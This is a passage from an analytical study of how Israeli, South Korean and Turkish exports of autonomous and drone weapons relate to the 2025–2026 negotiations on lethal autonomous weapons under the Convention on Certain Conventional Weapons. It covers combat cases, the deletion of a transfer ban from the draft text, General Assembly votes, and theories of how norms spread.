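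Pakistan at first objected that India had violated its territory and killed a civilian. Four months later, in a Security Council debate on artificial intelligence, its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, also raised autonomy, saying that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. This is a rare case of a government objecting to the autonomy of an exported weapon after its use in combat. Pakistan had called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, so the complaint was consistent with its policy, but it was also a convenient way to criticise India. It is not publicly known whether the Harops selected their own targets.

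India was angry at Turkey for supporting Pakistan. It withdrew the security clearance of Çelebi, a Turkish company that handled baggage and cargo at Indian airports, and many Indians cancelled holidays in Turkey. This hurt Turkish businesses, but Baykar and STM had no significant Indian sales to lose. Israel and India remained close partners, and no published figures show whether the fighting changed orders for the Harop.

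Sudan's army has flown Turkish TB2s in the country's civil war. The Washington Post reported in March 2025 that Baykar had sold the army about $120 million worth of drones and warheads, under a contract with a state arms company that the United States had sanctioned. The opposing Rapid Support Forces have used Chinese-made drones, which the United Arab Emirates reportedly supplied, though it denies arming the group. Critics argue that these sales prolong the war, evade sanctions and contribute to civilian deaths. They have had little reason to mention autonomy, because the drones have human operators. Turkey's arms exports kept growing, though one customer in Africa has little effect on the total.

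### South Korean interceptors over the Emirates

South Korea's M-SAM II air-defence system was first used in combat when Iran attacked the United Arab Emirates with missiles and drones after the war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Binnie writes in *Third M-SAM II reportedly arrives in UAE* that the two batteries then in the country had fired more than 60 missiles by June, with a reported success rate of about 96 per cent.

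That percentage may be accurate, but it calls for some caution because every version of it came from South Korea, which wants to sell the system. The Korea Times' *UAE seeks faster delivery of Korean air defense system* (2026) carried it on 6 March, within a week of the first attacks, and Ynetnews' *Iran war gives South Korean air defense system its baptism of fire* attributes it to a South Korean lawmaker. In May the manufacturer, LIG D&A (formerly LIG Nex1), reported 29 interceptions from 30 launches, as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Attack on UAE nuclear plant raises profile of Korean-made air defense system*. By June the number of launches had doubled, but the reported rate was still about 96 per cent.

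The Emirati figures cover all of the country's air defences, including American Patriots and, reportedly, Israeli Arrows. At one point the defence ministry counted 494 interceptions of 534 ballistic missiles, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Middle Eastern Countries Anxious Over Iran Conflict Send 'SOS' to South Korea*. By early May the ministry had reported intercepting more than 2,200 drones and 500 ballistic missiles. If the manufacturer's count was up to date, the M-SAM II was responsible for only about one per cent of these interceptions. On 17 May the Emirates shot down two of three drones heading for the Barakah nuclear power plant, and the third hit a generator. The Emirati announcement didn't name the system that fired, but the Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the attack had raised the M-SAM II's profile.

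Computers did much of the work in these interceptions, but public accounts don't show whether crews approved each launch. The defence was therefore automated and possibly autonomous, and hardly anyone objected to it in either form. Two Iranian officials complained about which side a country had taken. AFP's *UAE rejects 'Iranian claims' after Tehran alleged role in war* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the Emirates "an active partner in this aggression". Kim's *Iranian Official Warns* (2026) reported that an Iranian official warned South Korea in September about joining American operations in the Strait of Hormuz.

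If anything, governments wanted more of these weapons. The Emirates sent transport aircraft to South Korea to collect M-SAM II missiles and, in June, a third battery. Saudi Arabia and Iraq, which had ordered the system but not yet received it, asked for emergency deliveries. In September President Trump shared a newspaper column arguing that Washington should press Seoul to sell the system to Ukraine.

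New contracts have been slower to appear. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Iraq placed all of the existing orders, worth $9.5 billion, before the war, according to 최 (2026), in *리야드 공항까지 피격…사우디 방공망 점검에 K방산 촉각*. In mid-October Qatar and Kuwait were interested but had not signed. LIG D&A was limited in how much it could promise because factories were already busy with earlier orders. Hanwha did sign an agreement with the Emirati company EDGE in September to work on an integrated air-defence network, according to 함 (2026), in *천궁-II 넘어 UAE 방공망까지... 한화, UAE서 다계층 방공체계 사업 추진*. In November Saudi Arabia turned to South Korea and Ukraine for help with its air defences, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV, which cited the Los Angeles Times in *UAE nears $800-million deal to buy Indian missiles* (2026).

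However, states can buy autonomous weapons without approving of them. The Financial News' *While the U.S. and Iran Observe a Truce, Gulf States Go All-In* (2026) attributes the rush to buy to depleted stocks of interceptors. A government that has run out of Patriot missiles may buy whatever it can get, without any view on how much the software should decide.

The response to a failed air defence is better evidence of expectation. On 10 October missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement hit Riyadh's international airport and killed twelve people. Saudi officials began investigating why their air defences, which rely mainly on American systems, had not detected and stopped the attack. People now expect a wealthy state to have defences that react faster than a human could, and they blame it when those defences fail. This is a norm in the full sense, but it covers only weapons that shoot down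 missiles and drones.

### The Shahed, copied by Russia and the United States

Iran's Shahed-136 shows that a great power will copy a weapon from a much smaller seller. The Shahed is a cheap one-way attack drone with a range of well over 1,000 kilometres. Soldiers load a target's coordinates before launch, and the drone flies there using satellite and inertial navigation. Because people choose the target, the basic model isn't an autonomous weapon.

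Russia began launching Shaheds at Ukraine in September 2022, under the name Geran-2. Iran denied supplying them, then admitted in November that it had sent a small number before the invasion. By 2023 Russia was setting up its own production at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, with Iranian help. The Washington Post obtained leaked documents describing a plan to build 6,000 drones by the summer of 2025. In one night in September 2025 Russia launched about 800 attack drones and decoys, more than Iran could have supplied at short notice.

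Unlike the interceptors in the Gulf, the Shahed provoked loud protests. Ukraine downgraded its relations with Iran, and the European Union imposed sanctions on the drone's manufacturer and on Iranian officers. The United States, Britain and France argued that the transfers broke a Security Council resolution. Ukraine and its allies also condemned Russia for attacking homes and power stations. The protests hurt Iran but did not stop the trade. Russia liked the drone enough to build its own, so Iran lost some of its market for complete drones.

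The United States has copied the design as well. In December 2025 its military command for the Middle East announced a squadron of one-way attack drones called LUCAS, which an American company had developed by studying the Shahed. The United States had condemned Iran for supplying such drones and Russia for the way it used them, but it evidently did not object to the type of weapon. Rival states now accept cheap one-way attack drones with ranges of hundreds of kilometres, provided they are aimed at military targets.

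This is the clearest example of copying in these cases, and Bode and Huelss's theory explains it well. Russia needed a cheaper way to attack distant targets, and the United States did not want to lack a weapon that its adversaries had. But both copied the price, the range and the tactic of launching drones in large numbers, and neither had to accept that a machine may choose whom to kill in order to do so.

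The design may still help such machines spread. In 2025 Ukrainian officials examining Russian wreckage reported finding a version with a camera and an American-made Nvidia computer, which they said could recognise targets. They had reasons to emphasise the threat from an enemy's weapon, and a computer of that kind could also be used for navigation. If the reports are right, Russia has added target recognition, which the original seller left out, to a copied airframe.

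### What governments objected to

| Case | Who objected | Main grounds | Sales afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu, Libya, 2020 | Campaigners; UN experts | Lack of human control; breach of the arms embargo | Rose |
| Harop and TB2, Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Armenia; Canada | Arming an enemy; broken assurances | Rose |
| Harop, India and Pakistan, 2025 | Pakistan | Violated territory and a civilian death; later, autonomy | Unknown |
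| TB2, Sudan, 2023 onwards | Human rights groups; Western critics | Prolonging the war; evading sanctions | Turkey's total exports rose |
| M-SAM II, Emirates, 2026 | Nobody prominent | None concerning the weapon | Requests rose; few new contracts yet |
| Shahed, Ukraine, 2022 onwards | Ukraine, EU, United States and others | Attacks on civilians; illegal transfers | Rose, then Russia built its own |

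Only the campaigners in the Libyan case and, belatedly, Pakistan made autonomy a main objection. Governments objected much more often to the seller's choice of customer or to the people and buildings that the weapon hit. They may seldom have had the chance to object to machines selecting targets, because people chose the targets of the TB2 and the basic Shahed, and nobody outside the armies concerned could tell whether a person or the weapon had chosen those of the Harop and the Kargu. This explanation is simpler than supposing that governments don't mind machines selecting targets.

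The sales figures have a similar weakness. Sales rose after most of these wars, but so did global demand for arms. Companies also publicise successes more than failures, so a weapon that performed badly might lose customers without anyone announcing it. The figures do rule out the idea that controversy reliably drives buyers away.

Two manufacturers have spoken differently about human control of weapons that hunt people. In 2021 STM's chief executive answered the claims about Libya by insisting that a person presses the button. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose drones attacked the field near Bakhmut in 2024, said openly that his company's AI had identified the targets. If more manufacturers speak as he did, and their customers don't object, the expectation that a human gives the order to attack will have weakened. But Kokhanovskyy was describing his own country's defence against an invasion to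 an audience likely to sympathise, while STM was trying to sell the Kargu to foreign governments.

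## Israel, South Korea and Turkey in the treaty talks

Any one of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can stop the others from adopting a text. The *Final report* of their 2025 meeting recalls the mandate of the Group of Governmental Experts, which In den Bosch read out, according to a United Nations transcript. The mandate required the Group to formulate the elements of an instrument "by consensus", meaning that no government formally objects. Israel, South Korea and Turkey therefore each have as much formal power over the text as the United States or China.

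### How one state can block a text

Governments rarely need to use this veto openly. Before a chair asks whether anyone objects to a report, delegations say which sentences they can't accept. The chair can then remove a disputed sentence, or keep it and risk losing the whole report, so a sentence can be removed even if most delegations want it.

The veto is more useful to governments that are content with the present law. If Israel blocked a text for being too strong, it would keep the existing law, which it says is enough. Austria would get no text at all by blocking one for being too weak, and it would consider that worse than a weak text. Negotiators know this, so the pressure to give way falls mainly on governments that want new rules. Austria told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, but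 it still joined the consensus.

Governments can escape the veto by negotiating elsewhere. Frustration with the CCW helped push states to negotiate two treaties outside it, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Turkey later joined the mine treaty, but Israel and South Korea have not, and none of the three has joined the cluster munitions treaty. States could adopt a strong text more easily outside the CCW, but it would be harder to apply to these exporters. A new CCW protocol would also bind only the states that accepted it.

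### From a set of elements to a two-year mandate

The Group adopted its report late on Friday 4 September 2026, after the chair suspended the last meeting for more bargaining. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Group's mandate left open whether the elements would become part of a treaty. Several delegations accepted wording they disliked because they expected to return to it later.

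The parties then had to decide what to do with the elements. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 parties. In the United Nations' transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate. India wanted more time to deliberate. The United States suggested a mandate of several years, with subgroups for legal and technical questions, and Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

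On the eve of the conference, Le Poidevin reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Reuters, 2026) that Israel, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. One diplomat told her that the outcome could still be a binding agreement, a non-binding one or a mix of both.

The review conference was due to end on 20 November but ran over by a day. It gave the Group two years to draft an instrument and left the instrument's legal force undecided. This goes further than the previous mandate, which did not require delegates to write the instrument itself. The instrument could be a protocol, a political declaration or a document with some binding parts. Governments that want a treaty can work towards one, while those that don't can take part in the drafting and still object at the end. Neither Israel nor Turkey blocked the mandate.

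### What the elements ask of exporters

According to In den Bosch, the main contents of the adopted report are a characterisation of the weapons, the application of international humanitarian law, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility for what the weapons do. The comparison below is between the December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and the outcome as delegations described it in September.

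| Subject | December 2025 draft | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling weapons that can't be used lawfully | Forbidden, along with making, acquiring or stockpiling them | Removed by the chair on 3 September |
| Using a weapon whose effects users can't anticipate and limit | Forbidden | Missing, according to Brazil |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
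| Legal review of new weapons | Recommended | Kept; Turkey says each state follows its own obligations |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Recommended if the change has a significant impact | Left for later, according to France and the United States |
| Significant changes to mission parameters by the weapon itself | Not without human intervention | Left for later, according to France |

After the ban on sales, the dropped provision that matters most to an exporter is the review of modified weapons. Suppose IAI delivers Mini Harpys without their autonomous mode and adds it two years later. The December draft recommended that the army using them review such a change. The adopted elements apparently don't recommend this, although a buyer that is party to Additional Protocol I may have to review the munitions again anyway. The delegations disagreed about how large a change should trigger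 a review. New Zealand pointed out that an army might have to carry out a review just to learn whether the change was large enough to need one.

Under the adopted elements, people should be able to understand a weapon's use and its likely effects in different circumstances. A buyer would find this hard without the manufacturer's test results, which might show, for example, how often a seeker confuses two kinds of radar and what the munition does after losing a signal. Turkey's reservation about source code and training data matters because, if sellers can withhold both, buyers have to trust the manufacturer's test results or run their own trials.

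An earlier version would have given buyers more to ask for, because during 2026 In den Bosch added a requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Pakistan's delegate explained the purpose of each word, according to a United Nations transcript. A commander can't judge an attack in advance unless the weapon's behaviour is predictable, and that judgement is of little use unless the weapon behaves the same way each time. Afterwards, investigators can't establish who was responsible unless they can trace and explain what the weapon did.

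India and Russia objected that some of these terms had no agreed meaning. Turkey said that absolute predictability was "not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", and asked to qualify the wording with "adequately". France made a similar request. Turkey's objection to the wording was reasonable, and adding a qualifier would have met it. But according to Brazil, the adopted report does not mention the weapons' predictability or reliability, or traceability in their use.

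### The deleted ban on transfers

The December draft said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. States could keep small numbers of these weapons for training or for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them when they were no longer needed. By the summer of 2026, the text no longer included this exception, and the ban had become paragraph 34.

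On 2 September Turkey asked to delete the paragraph. Its delegate said the paragraph created "a freestanding obligation" with direct consequences for defence planning, procurement and industrial policy, which did not belong in a non-binding document. She argued that international humanitarian law governs the use of weapons and does not generally forbid making or selling them, except through treaties that states negotiated for that purpose, such as those on chemical weapons and cluster munitions.

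Other countries besides Turkey also had doubts. India disliked extending the prohibitions beyond use, but was willing to work on the paragraph if the exception for countermeasures was restored. France offered new wording and said that experts still had to settle how the ban would affect research and who would be accountable after a transfer. According to another United Nations transcript from that day, Ukraine asked whether the ban was meant to be as absolute as the bans on weapons of mass destruction. Australia could accept the paragraph if negotiators later worked out the exceptions.

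In den Bosch removed the paragraph the next morning. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that some delegations couldn't accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He added that the subject might return in negotiations on an instrument. Austria, Belgium and Brazil immediately said they regretted the decision. According to the transcript of the afternoon session, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines then did the same, and Cuba said that most of the room had supported the paragraph.

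The ban does not seem to have reappeared before the Group adopted the report the following night. Turkey joined the consensus, and a week later Austria was still complaining about deleted paragraphs. Armenia, whose forces faced Harops and TB2s in 2020, had wanted the text to cover risky transfers and diversion, in which weapons reach someone other than the intended user. India also raised diversion and said nobody had objected. A sentence on that risk might therefore have entered the report, but it would not have replaced a ban.

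### What the ban would have added

Existing law restricts some sales. A state may not knowingly help another state break international law. The Arms Trade Treaty also prohibits some exports, but of the three exporters it binds only South Korea. Whether these rules bar a sale depends on the buyer and on what the seller knows.

The deleted paragraph's restrictions depended on the weapon itself. A munition that attacks anything warm, for example, can't tell a soldier from a farmer. If it could never be used lawfully, a government following the paragraph couldn't sell it, even to a careful ally that promised only to store it, or let a company based in its country stockpile it for later. Existing law on the use of weapons doesn't clearly forbid such sales or stockpiling.

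But the paragraph covers only weapons that "cannot be used in compliance with IHL", and nearly every weapon has some lawful use. The manufacturer of the heat-seeking munition would say that an army could use it lawfully against a column of tanks in an empty desert. A lawful use is even easier to identify for the Harpy, because over open sea the only radars it found might be on enemy warships. The paragraph would therefore probably not have stopped any known sale by Israel, South Korea or Turkey.

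The paragraph's effect would have grown if states later banned particular kinds of autonomous weapon. If a future instrument outlawed those that select people as targets, the paragraph would also have barred their production and sale, because it covered weapons that can't be used lawfully. An exporter that expected such a ban had a good reason to oppose the paragraph early.

Turkey's legal argument is accurate but leaves out a precedent. The CCW's own 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons forbids its parties to transfer them to anyone, so a transfer ban would be normal in a CCW protocol. Turkey's objection was stronger when applied to a document that wasn't supposed to create obligations.

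### Israel: the result and not the procedure

Israel said on 1 September that "current IHL is sufficient for regulating the use of any weapon system" with autonomous capabilities. Most of its statement, according to the United Nations transcript, concerned how much the text should prescribe about human involvement. Israel had objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because readers might think it requires someone to control the weapon throughout its operation. It supported changing the phrase to "control and human judgment".

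Delegates on both sides thought this small change mattered. Pakistan argued that "control" by itself could include control by a machine. Norway was very sceptical for a related reason, since it wanted the text to stress that people must be able to direct the weapon. Britain and Japan joined Israel in supporting the new order.

Israel also wanted to delete a requirement that people determine, based on an attack's expected effects, that using the weapon would be lawful. It feared that this would require a human decision for each use. It argued that people can also exercise judgment through "system design, operational parameters, mission planning and activation". If so, engineers at an arms company make part of the judgment, perhaps years before the attack and for a customer they have never met. That suits a country that exports finished munitions, although Israel was arguing about its own obligations,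 not sales.

Israel also asked for two similar changes to the draft. It wanted the measures for exercising control to apply only "where appropriate", and it wanted a weapon to be allowed to modify its mission parameters as long as this didn't lead to a violation of IHL. The draft would have required a person to make or authorise any such modification. A loitering munition that extended its own search area after finding nothing would break the draft's rule, but Israel's wording would allow this unless the extension made the attack unlawful.

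### Turkey: consensus with reservations

Turkey bargained over individual verbs, seeking "should" in place of "must" in several paragraphs, including one on holding individuals accountable. It argued that the law on individual criminal responsibility is still unsettled when a weapon identifies, selects and engages a target by itself. In den Bosch replied that this difficulty was why the draft mentioned traceability, predictability and reliability. Two days later, the adopted text apparently no longer contained those requirements.

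Two other requests reflect Turkey's position as a military power and exporter. It asked that a state's duty to prevent violations apply only on its own territory, because wording based on jurisdiction might extend the duty abroad. The difference matters to Turkey because it has sent forces to Syria and Libya. Turkey also wanted the record to state that measures against bias shouldn't discourage AI models that keep working when an enemy jams communications. Turkish companies sell drones with that ability.

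On the last day, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said it was ready to join the consensus on certain conditions. The Group's work should not "constitute the basis for a legally binding instrument", and nothing in the report should affect "legitimate research, development and industrial activities". Turkey interpreted every "must" as restating obligations that a state already had. A government that joins a consensus on these terms avoids blame for blocking it, and can later cite its statement against anyone who treats the text as new law.

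Turkey called the elements "a solid basis" for further work, so it doesn't reject the process. It wants the CCW to record where states agree without producing a treaty. The November mandate permits that outcome, but it also permits a treaty.

### South Korea: everyone in the same room

South Korea was the easiest of the three for the chair to satisfy because it was ready to accept his text unchanged. Israel's delegate said South Korea shared Israel's view that the measures for exercising control were not a list of requirements for every situation. That puts South Korea's position closer to Israel's than its conciliatory tone suggests.

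A week later it told the preparatory meeting that the Group was the most appropriate forum and stressed "the importance of bringing all major states into the process". It warned against competing efforts elsewhere. Unlike the Philippines, it didn't ask for a mandate to negotiate, and it said nothing for or against a binding treaty.

South Korea has its own reason to insist on wide participation. Its main adversary, North Korea, isn't a party to the CCW, so a strict treaty could restrict South Korea's army without restricting North Korea's. South Korea has stayed out of the mine treaty largely because of its border with the North. But requiring all major states to take part gives those states a great deal of influence over how strict the rules can be.

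### Votes and voluntary commitments

The General Assembly decides by majority, so governments there have to show where they stand, and no single government can block the result. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. In December 2023 it asked the Secretary-General to collect views on these weapons, and its 2024 resolution arranged consultations in New York. In 2025 it urged the CCW parties to finish the elements with a view to future negotiations.

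Outside the United Nations, governments have made voluntary commitments at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In 2023 the United States also launched a Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy. Under the declaration, states should review and test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

| | Israel | South Korea | Turkey |
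|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 (152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining) | Abstained | For | Abstained |
| General Assembly, December 2024 (166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining) | Abstained | For | Abstained |
| General Assembly, December 2025 (164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining) | Against | For | Abstained |
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Attended, did not endorse | Co-hosted and endorsed | Endorsed |
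| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Apparently did not endorse | Hosted and endorsed | Apparently endorsed |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Not among the signatories named in press reports | Endorsed | Not among the signatories named in press reports |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The votes are firmer evidence than the summit entries because governments can add their names to a declaration later. Israel switched from abstaining to voting against when the resolution began to mention negotiations. The United States also voted against the third resolution after supporting the first two, so Israel may have been following its ally as much as responding to the text.

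All three exporters could endorse the Political Declaration because it requires little of them as sellers. It covers how a state develops and uses its own systems, bans no type of weapon, and sets no conditions on exports. Israel could endorse it while opposing a treaty because a promise to test its weapons carefully does not let other governments decide which weapons it may have.

### South Korea as exporter and host

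South Korea co-hosted the first REAIM summit with the Netherlands and held the second in Seoul. The two countries also put forward a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024. The Netherlands, South Korea's closest partner in the voluntary REAIM process, also provided the chair of the GGE, which holds the formal talks.

Hosting a summit gives a country influence over the agenda and the first draft. South Korea has used this influence to promote commitments on the responsible use of military AI in general, including testing, training and human responsibility. South Korean arms companies can accept such commitments, and may find them useful when a customer asks whether a weapon is safe. The summit documents don't stop DoDAAM from selling a sentry gun with an automatic mode or require it to remove that mode.

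South Korea voted for all three General Assembly resolutions, which it didn't have to do, and the summits brought in governments and companies that rarely attend disarmament meetings in Geneva, so it would be too cynical to treat the summits as advertising. A better criticism is that the voluntary approach has been losing the states South Korea most wants to include. China endorsed the text from The Hague but not the one from Seoul. In A Coruña only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, compared with about 60 that endorsed each of the earlier texts, and neither the United States nor China signed.

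### The case for binding rules

Austria argues that letting each government interpret the general rules for itself will produce "a myriad of national approaches" that undermines international law. It wants a protocol that distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable weapons, and it said another round of discussion would not settle the questions left open by the last one. Brazil also wants a binding protocol and warned that the goal could not be postponed indefinitely. Mexico considered the elements strong enough to negotiate on, though it regretted the weak provisions on traceability and the definition of human control. All three argued that armies are adopting the technology faster than diplomats are writing rules for it.

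The Red Cross has made the most specific proposals. ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and restricting the rest to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, which are built for war. A school occupied by soldiers is a military objective only through its use, and stops being one when they leave. Software that recognises the building would not reliably detect that they had left.

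These two rules would affect the exported weapons very differently:

- The Harpy could probably remain on sale for use against military radars, though not against a civilian radar that an army had borrowed.
- Iron Dome and Trophy would be largely unaffected, because they target rockets and missiles.
- A Super aEgis II could not fire by itself at people approaching a fence.
- A Kargu with a fragmentation warhead would need an operator to choose each person it attacked.

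The Red Cross proposals draw a distinction that sellers already make when they advertise autonomy more freely for weapons that attack machines than for weapons that attack people. Israel, South Korea and Turkey would lose fewer sales under a binding rule based on this distinction than under a general ban on autonomous weapons, and their large air-defence sales would be mostly unaffected.

### The exporters' reply

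Israel's main answer is that armies must already distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever weapon they use. It says the law should be used to judge whether an attack was lawful, not to dictate how people and machines divide the work. Ireland's delegate called existing law "a floor, not a ceiling" and said that the CCW exists to develop more specific rules for particular weapons. The Red Cross pointed to the convention's protocol on mines, which repeats the general law and adds prohibitions and restrictions specific to mines. No rule of IHL expressly requires "human control", as Israel says, but that doesn't show that states shouldn't agree on one, just as the general law didn't make a protocol on mines unnecessary.

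The two sides disagree less about constant supervision than their slogans suggest. Singapore, which has no treaty text of its own, explained that an air-defence crew facing a missile seconds away couldn't intervene meaningfully while the system was operating. The Red Cross accepts that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but says that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. For a Harpy, a commander would have to consider what else was in the search area during the hours it was flying. Israel would give more weight to limits that people had set beforehand, including those built into the munition.

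Existing international humanitarian law (IHL) addresses the sale of autonomous weapons less well than their use. Israel says that current law is sufficient, while Turkey says that it governs use and doesn't generally forbid manufacture or transfer. If both are right, exporters outside the Arms Trade Treaty face few international legal limits on selling an autonomous weapon, apart from the rule against knowingly assisting a violation and any arms embargo. They can defend leaving exports to national licensing as a choice, but the lack of international limits isn't evidence that IHL already deals with the problem.

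Opponents of a quick treaty also say that it would achieve little without the main producers. Singapore put this most clearly, saying that an agreement would hardly be effective if states with significant capabilities stayed out. South Korea's emphasis on including all major states suggests a similar view. This is a serious problem for Austria and Mexico, because a protocol that the United States, Russia and Israel refused to join would leave out much of the industry. When an exporter makes this argument, though, it is partly circular, because the exporter could make the treaty more effective by joining.

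Not all of the exporters' customers share their views. The Philippines, a major buyer of South Korean arms, supports a mandate to negotiate and regretted the loss of the ban on transfers. Pakistan, Turkey's largest customer, wanted the measures on human control to be mandatory. The United Arab Emirates, which buys from both South Korea and Turkey and is building its own arms industry, took a position more typical of a seller, asking the Group to protect intellectual property and sensitive technical information when states exchange experience of legal reviews.

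## Whether sales or talks have shaped conduct more

When the Geneva talks produced an agreed characterisation of autonomous weapons in September 2026, Israel had for about three decades been selling a munition that picks its own targets. This fits the claim that sales shape conduct more than diplomacy does, but the order of events would be the same even if the sales had not affected conduct. A fair test needs falsifiable predictions from this claim and its rivals.

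### Four explanations and their predictions

If sales have shaped conduct more than talks have, makers' designs and buyers' requirements should become more alike before diplomats agree on any wording, and the wording should allow weapons that armies already own. This explanation is weaker if armies that buy the same weapon use it under very different rules, or if the agreed text restricts weapons that sell well.

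If the talks have shaped conduct more than sales have, there should be cases where manufacturers changed a design, their marketing or whom they sell to because of something diplomats said or agreed in Geneva. A change that merely came after the talks isn't enough to show this, since a company might also rewrite its brochure because of a scandal or a lost contract.

Exporters and their customers may both be copying the great powers. If so, smaller states would usually loosen or tighten their practice after the United States, China or Russia does.

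The last possibility is that cheap parts and wartime need affect every army in the same way. Cameras and processors are on sale everywhere, and jamming gives any army at war a reason to automate. If so, armies at war should end up with similar weapons whether they import or build them, and it should hardly matter who the seller is.

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, a war may create demand that a Turkish company then meets. But the explanations imply different outcomes had the sale not happened.

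### How a norm takes hold

The best-known account of how norms spread is a 1998 model by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. As *Norms and Norm Contestation* summarises it, "norm entrepreneurs" first put an issue on the international agenda. States that adopt the norm early then press others to follow, and those states do so to gain legitimacy, think well of themselves or conform. Once enough states have adopted it, the norm passes a tipping point, and eventually people take it for granted.

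Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a norm reaches its tipping point when roughly a third of all states adopt it, including some critical states without which it can't achieve its purpose. Their example is the ban on anti-personnel mines, which about 60 states supported by May 1997. France and Britain, which both made mines, began to support it that year, and more than 120 states signed the treaty in December.

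The more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons in 2026 make up over a third of the United Nations' 193 members. But a state can be willing to negotiate without accepting any particular rule, and the group lacks several critical states, including the United States, Russia and Israel, which all make these weapons and oppose binding rules. The mine ban spread without the United States, so a treaty can spread without one major producer, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would start with more producers absent.

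The model fits sales less well because it begins with someone trying to persuade others of what is right, and IAI sells the Harpy without arguing that software ought to choose targets. This is also why Bode and Huelss look for norms in practices.

Finnemore and Sikkink's approach has an advantage for this test because it separates evidence of a norm from the behaviour the norm is supposed to explain. Otherwise, every sale of a Harpy would count both as proof of a permissive norm and as proof of its effect. Sales show demand for the munition, but evidence of a norm has to come from somewhere else.

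Kim and Chung's *Comparision of Middle Power's Normalization Processes of Weapons* compares how middle powers have approached nuclear weapons, mines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons, and links the differences to status and to the kind of weapon. All four cases are diplomatic processes, including the summits on military AI that began in The Hague. The comparison may explain why South Korea hosts summits, but it can't show whether the country's exports matter more than the summits.

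### What the statistics on armed drones show

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, built a dataset of the countries that sought and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019, and looked for characteristics that predicted which countries would. Security threats such as terrorism explained only part of the pattern. Being a democracy made no significant difference until 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones. The study attributes this change to China's arrival as a seller. States seeking status were also more likely to pursue armed drones.

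The same three scholars gave the underlying counts in an article that Majalla reprinted as *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Another 18 countries obtained them by 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. The United States exported armed drones only to France in that period.

When China entered the market, a country's type of government started to affect whether it got the weapon. That would be hard to explain if demand alone had driven the spread, so it is good evidence that a new seller can change who gets a weapon. It gives little support to the claim about smaller exporters, since China is a great power.

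American reluctance to sell drones did not hold the market back, which counts against the idea that great powers set the standard. The Intercept (2019) also reported that this reluctance had failed to stop the spread of drones, and argued that the United States had meanwhile set a precedent of impunity with hundreds of strikes that killed civilians. Other governments seem to have copied American use of drones more readily than American caution about exporting them.

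Turkey then repeated China's success. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a think tank in Washington, records 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 per cent of them, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. In 2022 six countries acquired their first military drones, and all six chose Turkey's Bayraktar TB2. CNAS attributes the TB2's success to quick delivery and good press from its use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Price must have helped too, since the International Crisis Group puts a TB2 at about $5 million and the leading American model, the MQ-9 Reaper, at an estimated $20 million.

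A middle power can therefore change who owns a weapon, but the same dataset also supports the explanation that weapons spread because of wartime need. Loitering munitions date from the late 1980s, and CNAS finds that they attracted significant international interest only after Azerbaijan used them successfully in 2020. Israel's Harpy was on the market for most of the intervening period. If offering a weapon for sale were enough to spread it, buyers should have come much sooner.

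African purchases also point to demand. Small Wars Journal's *Africa’s Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) describes a dataset of 1,959 drones that 34 African countries have bought from 21 supplier countries since 1980, more than half of them since 2020. With that many suppliers, a government that one supplier turns away can usually try another.

Armed groups are a useful check because they take no part in the Geneva talks and can't easily sign arms contracts. Modern War Institute's *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption* covers 998 such groups from 1995 to 2019. Iranian sponsorship made a group more likely to adopt drones, but ties to other armed groups were the strongest predictor. Contact with people who already use drones apparently encourages adoption even without a sponsor, and a seller's instructors might have a similar effect on an army.

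If so, Turkey has more opportunity than Israel to pass on ways of fighting. India's World summarises research that classes Turkey and China as exporters seeking influence over their buyers. In that research's data, about 24 per cent of Turkey's drone sales from 2001 to 2023 came with a training agreement or were followed by one within three years, compared with about 2 per cent of Israel's. The researchers found these agreements by searching news reports, so they probably missed some. They also left out loitering munitions because they lacked reliable data.

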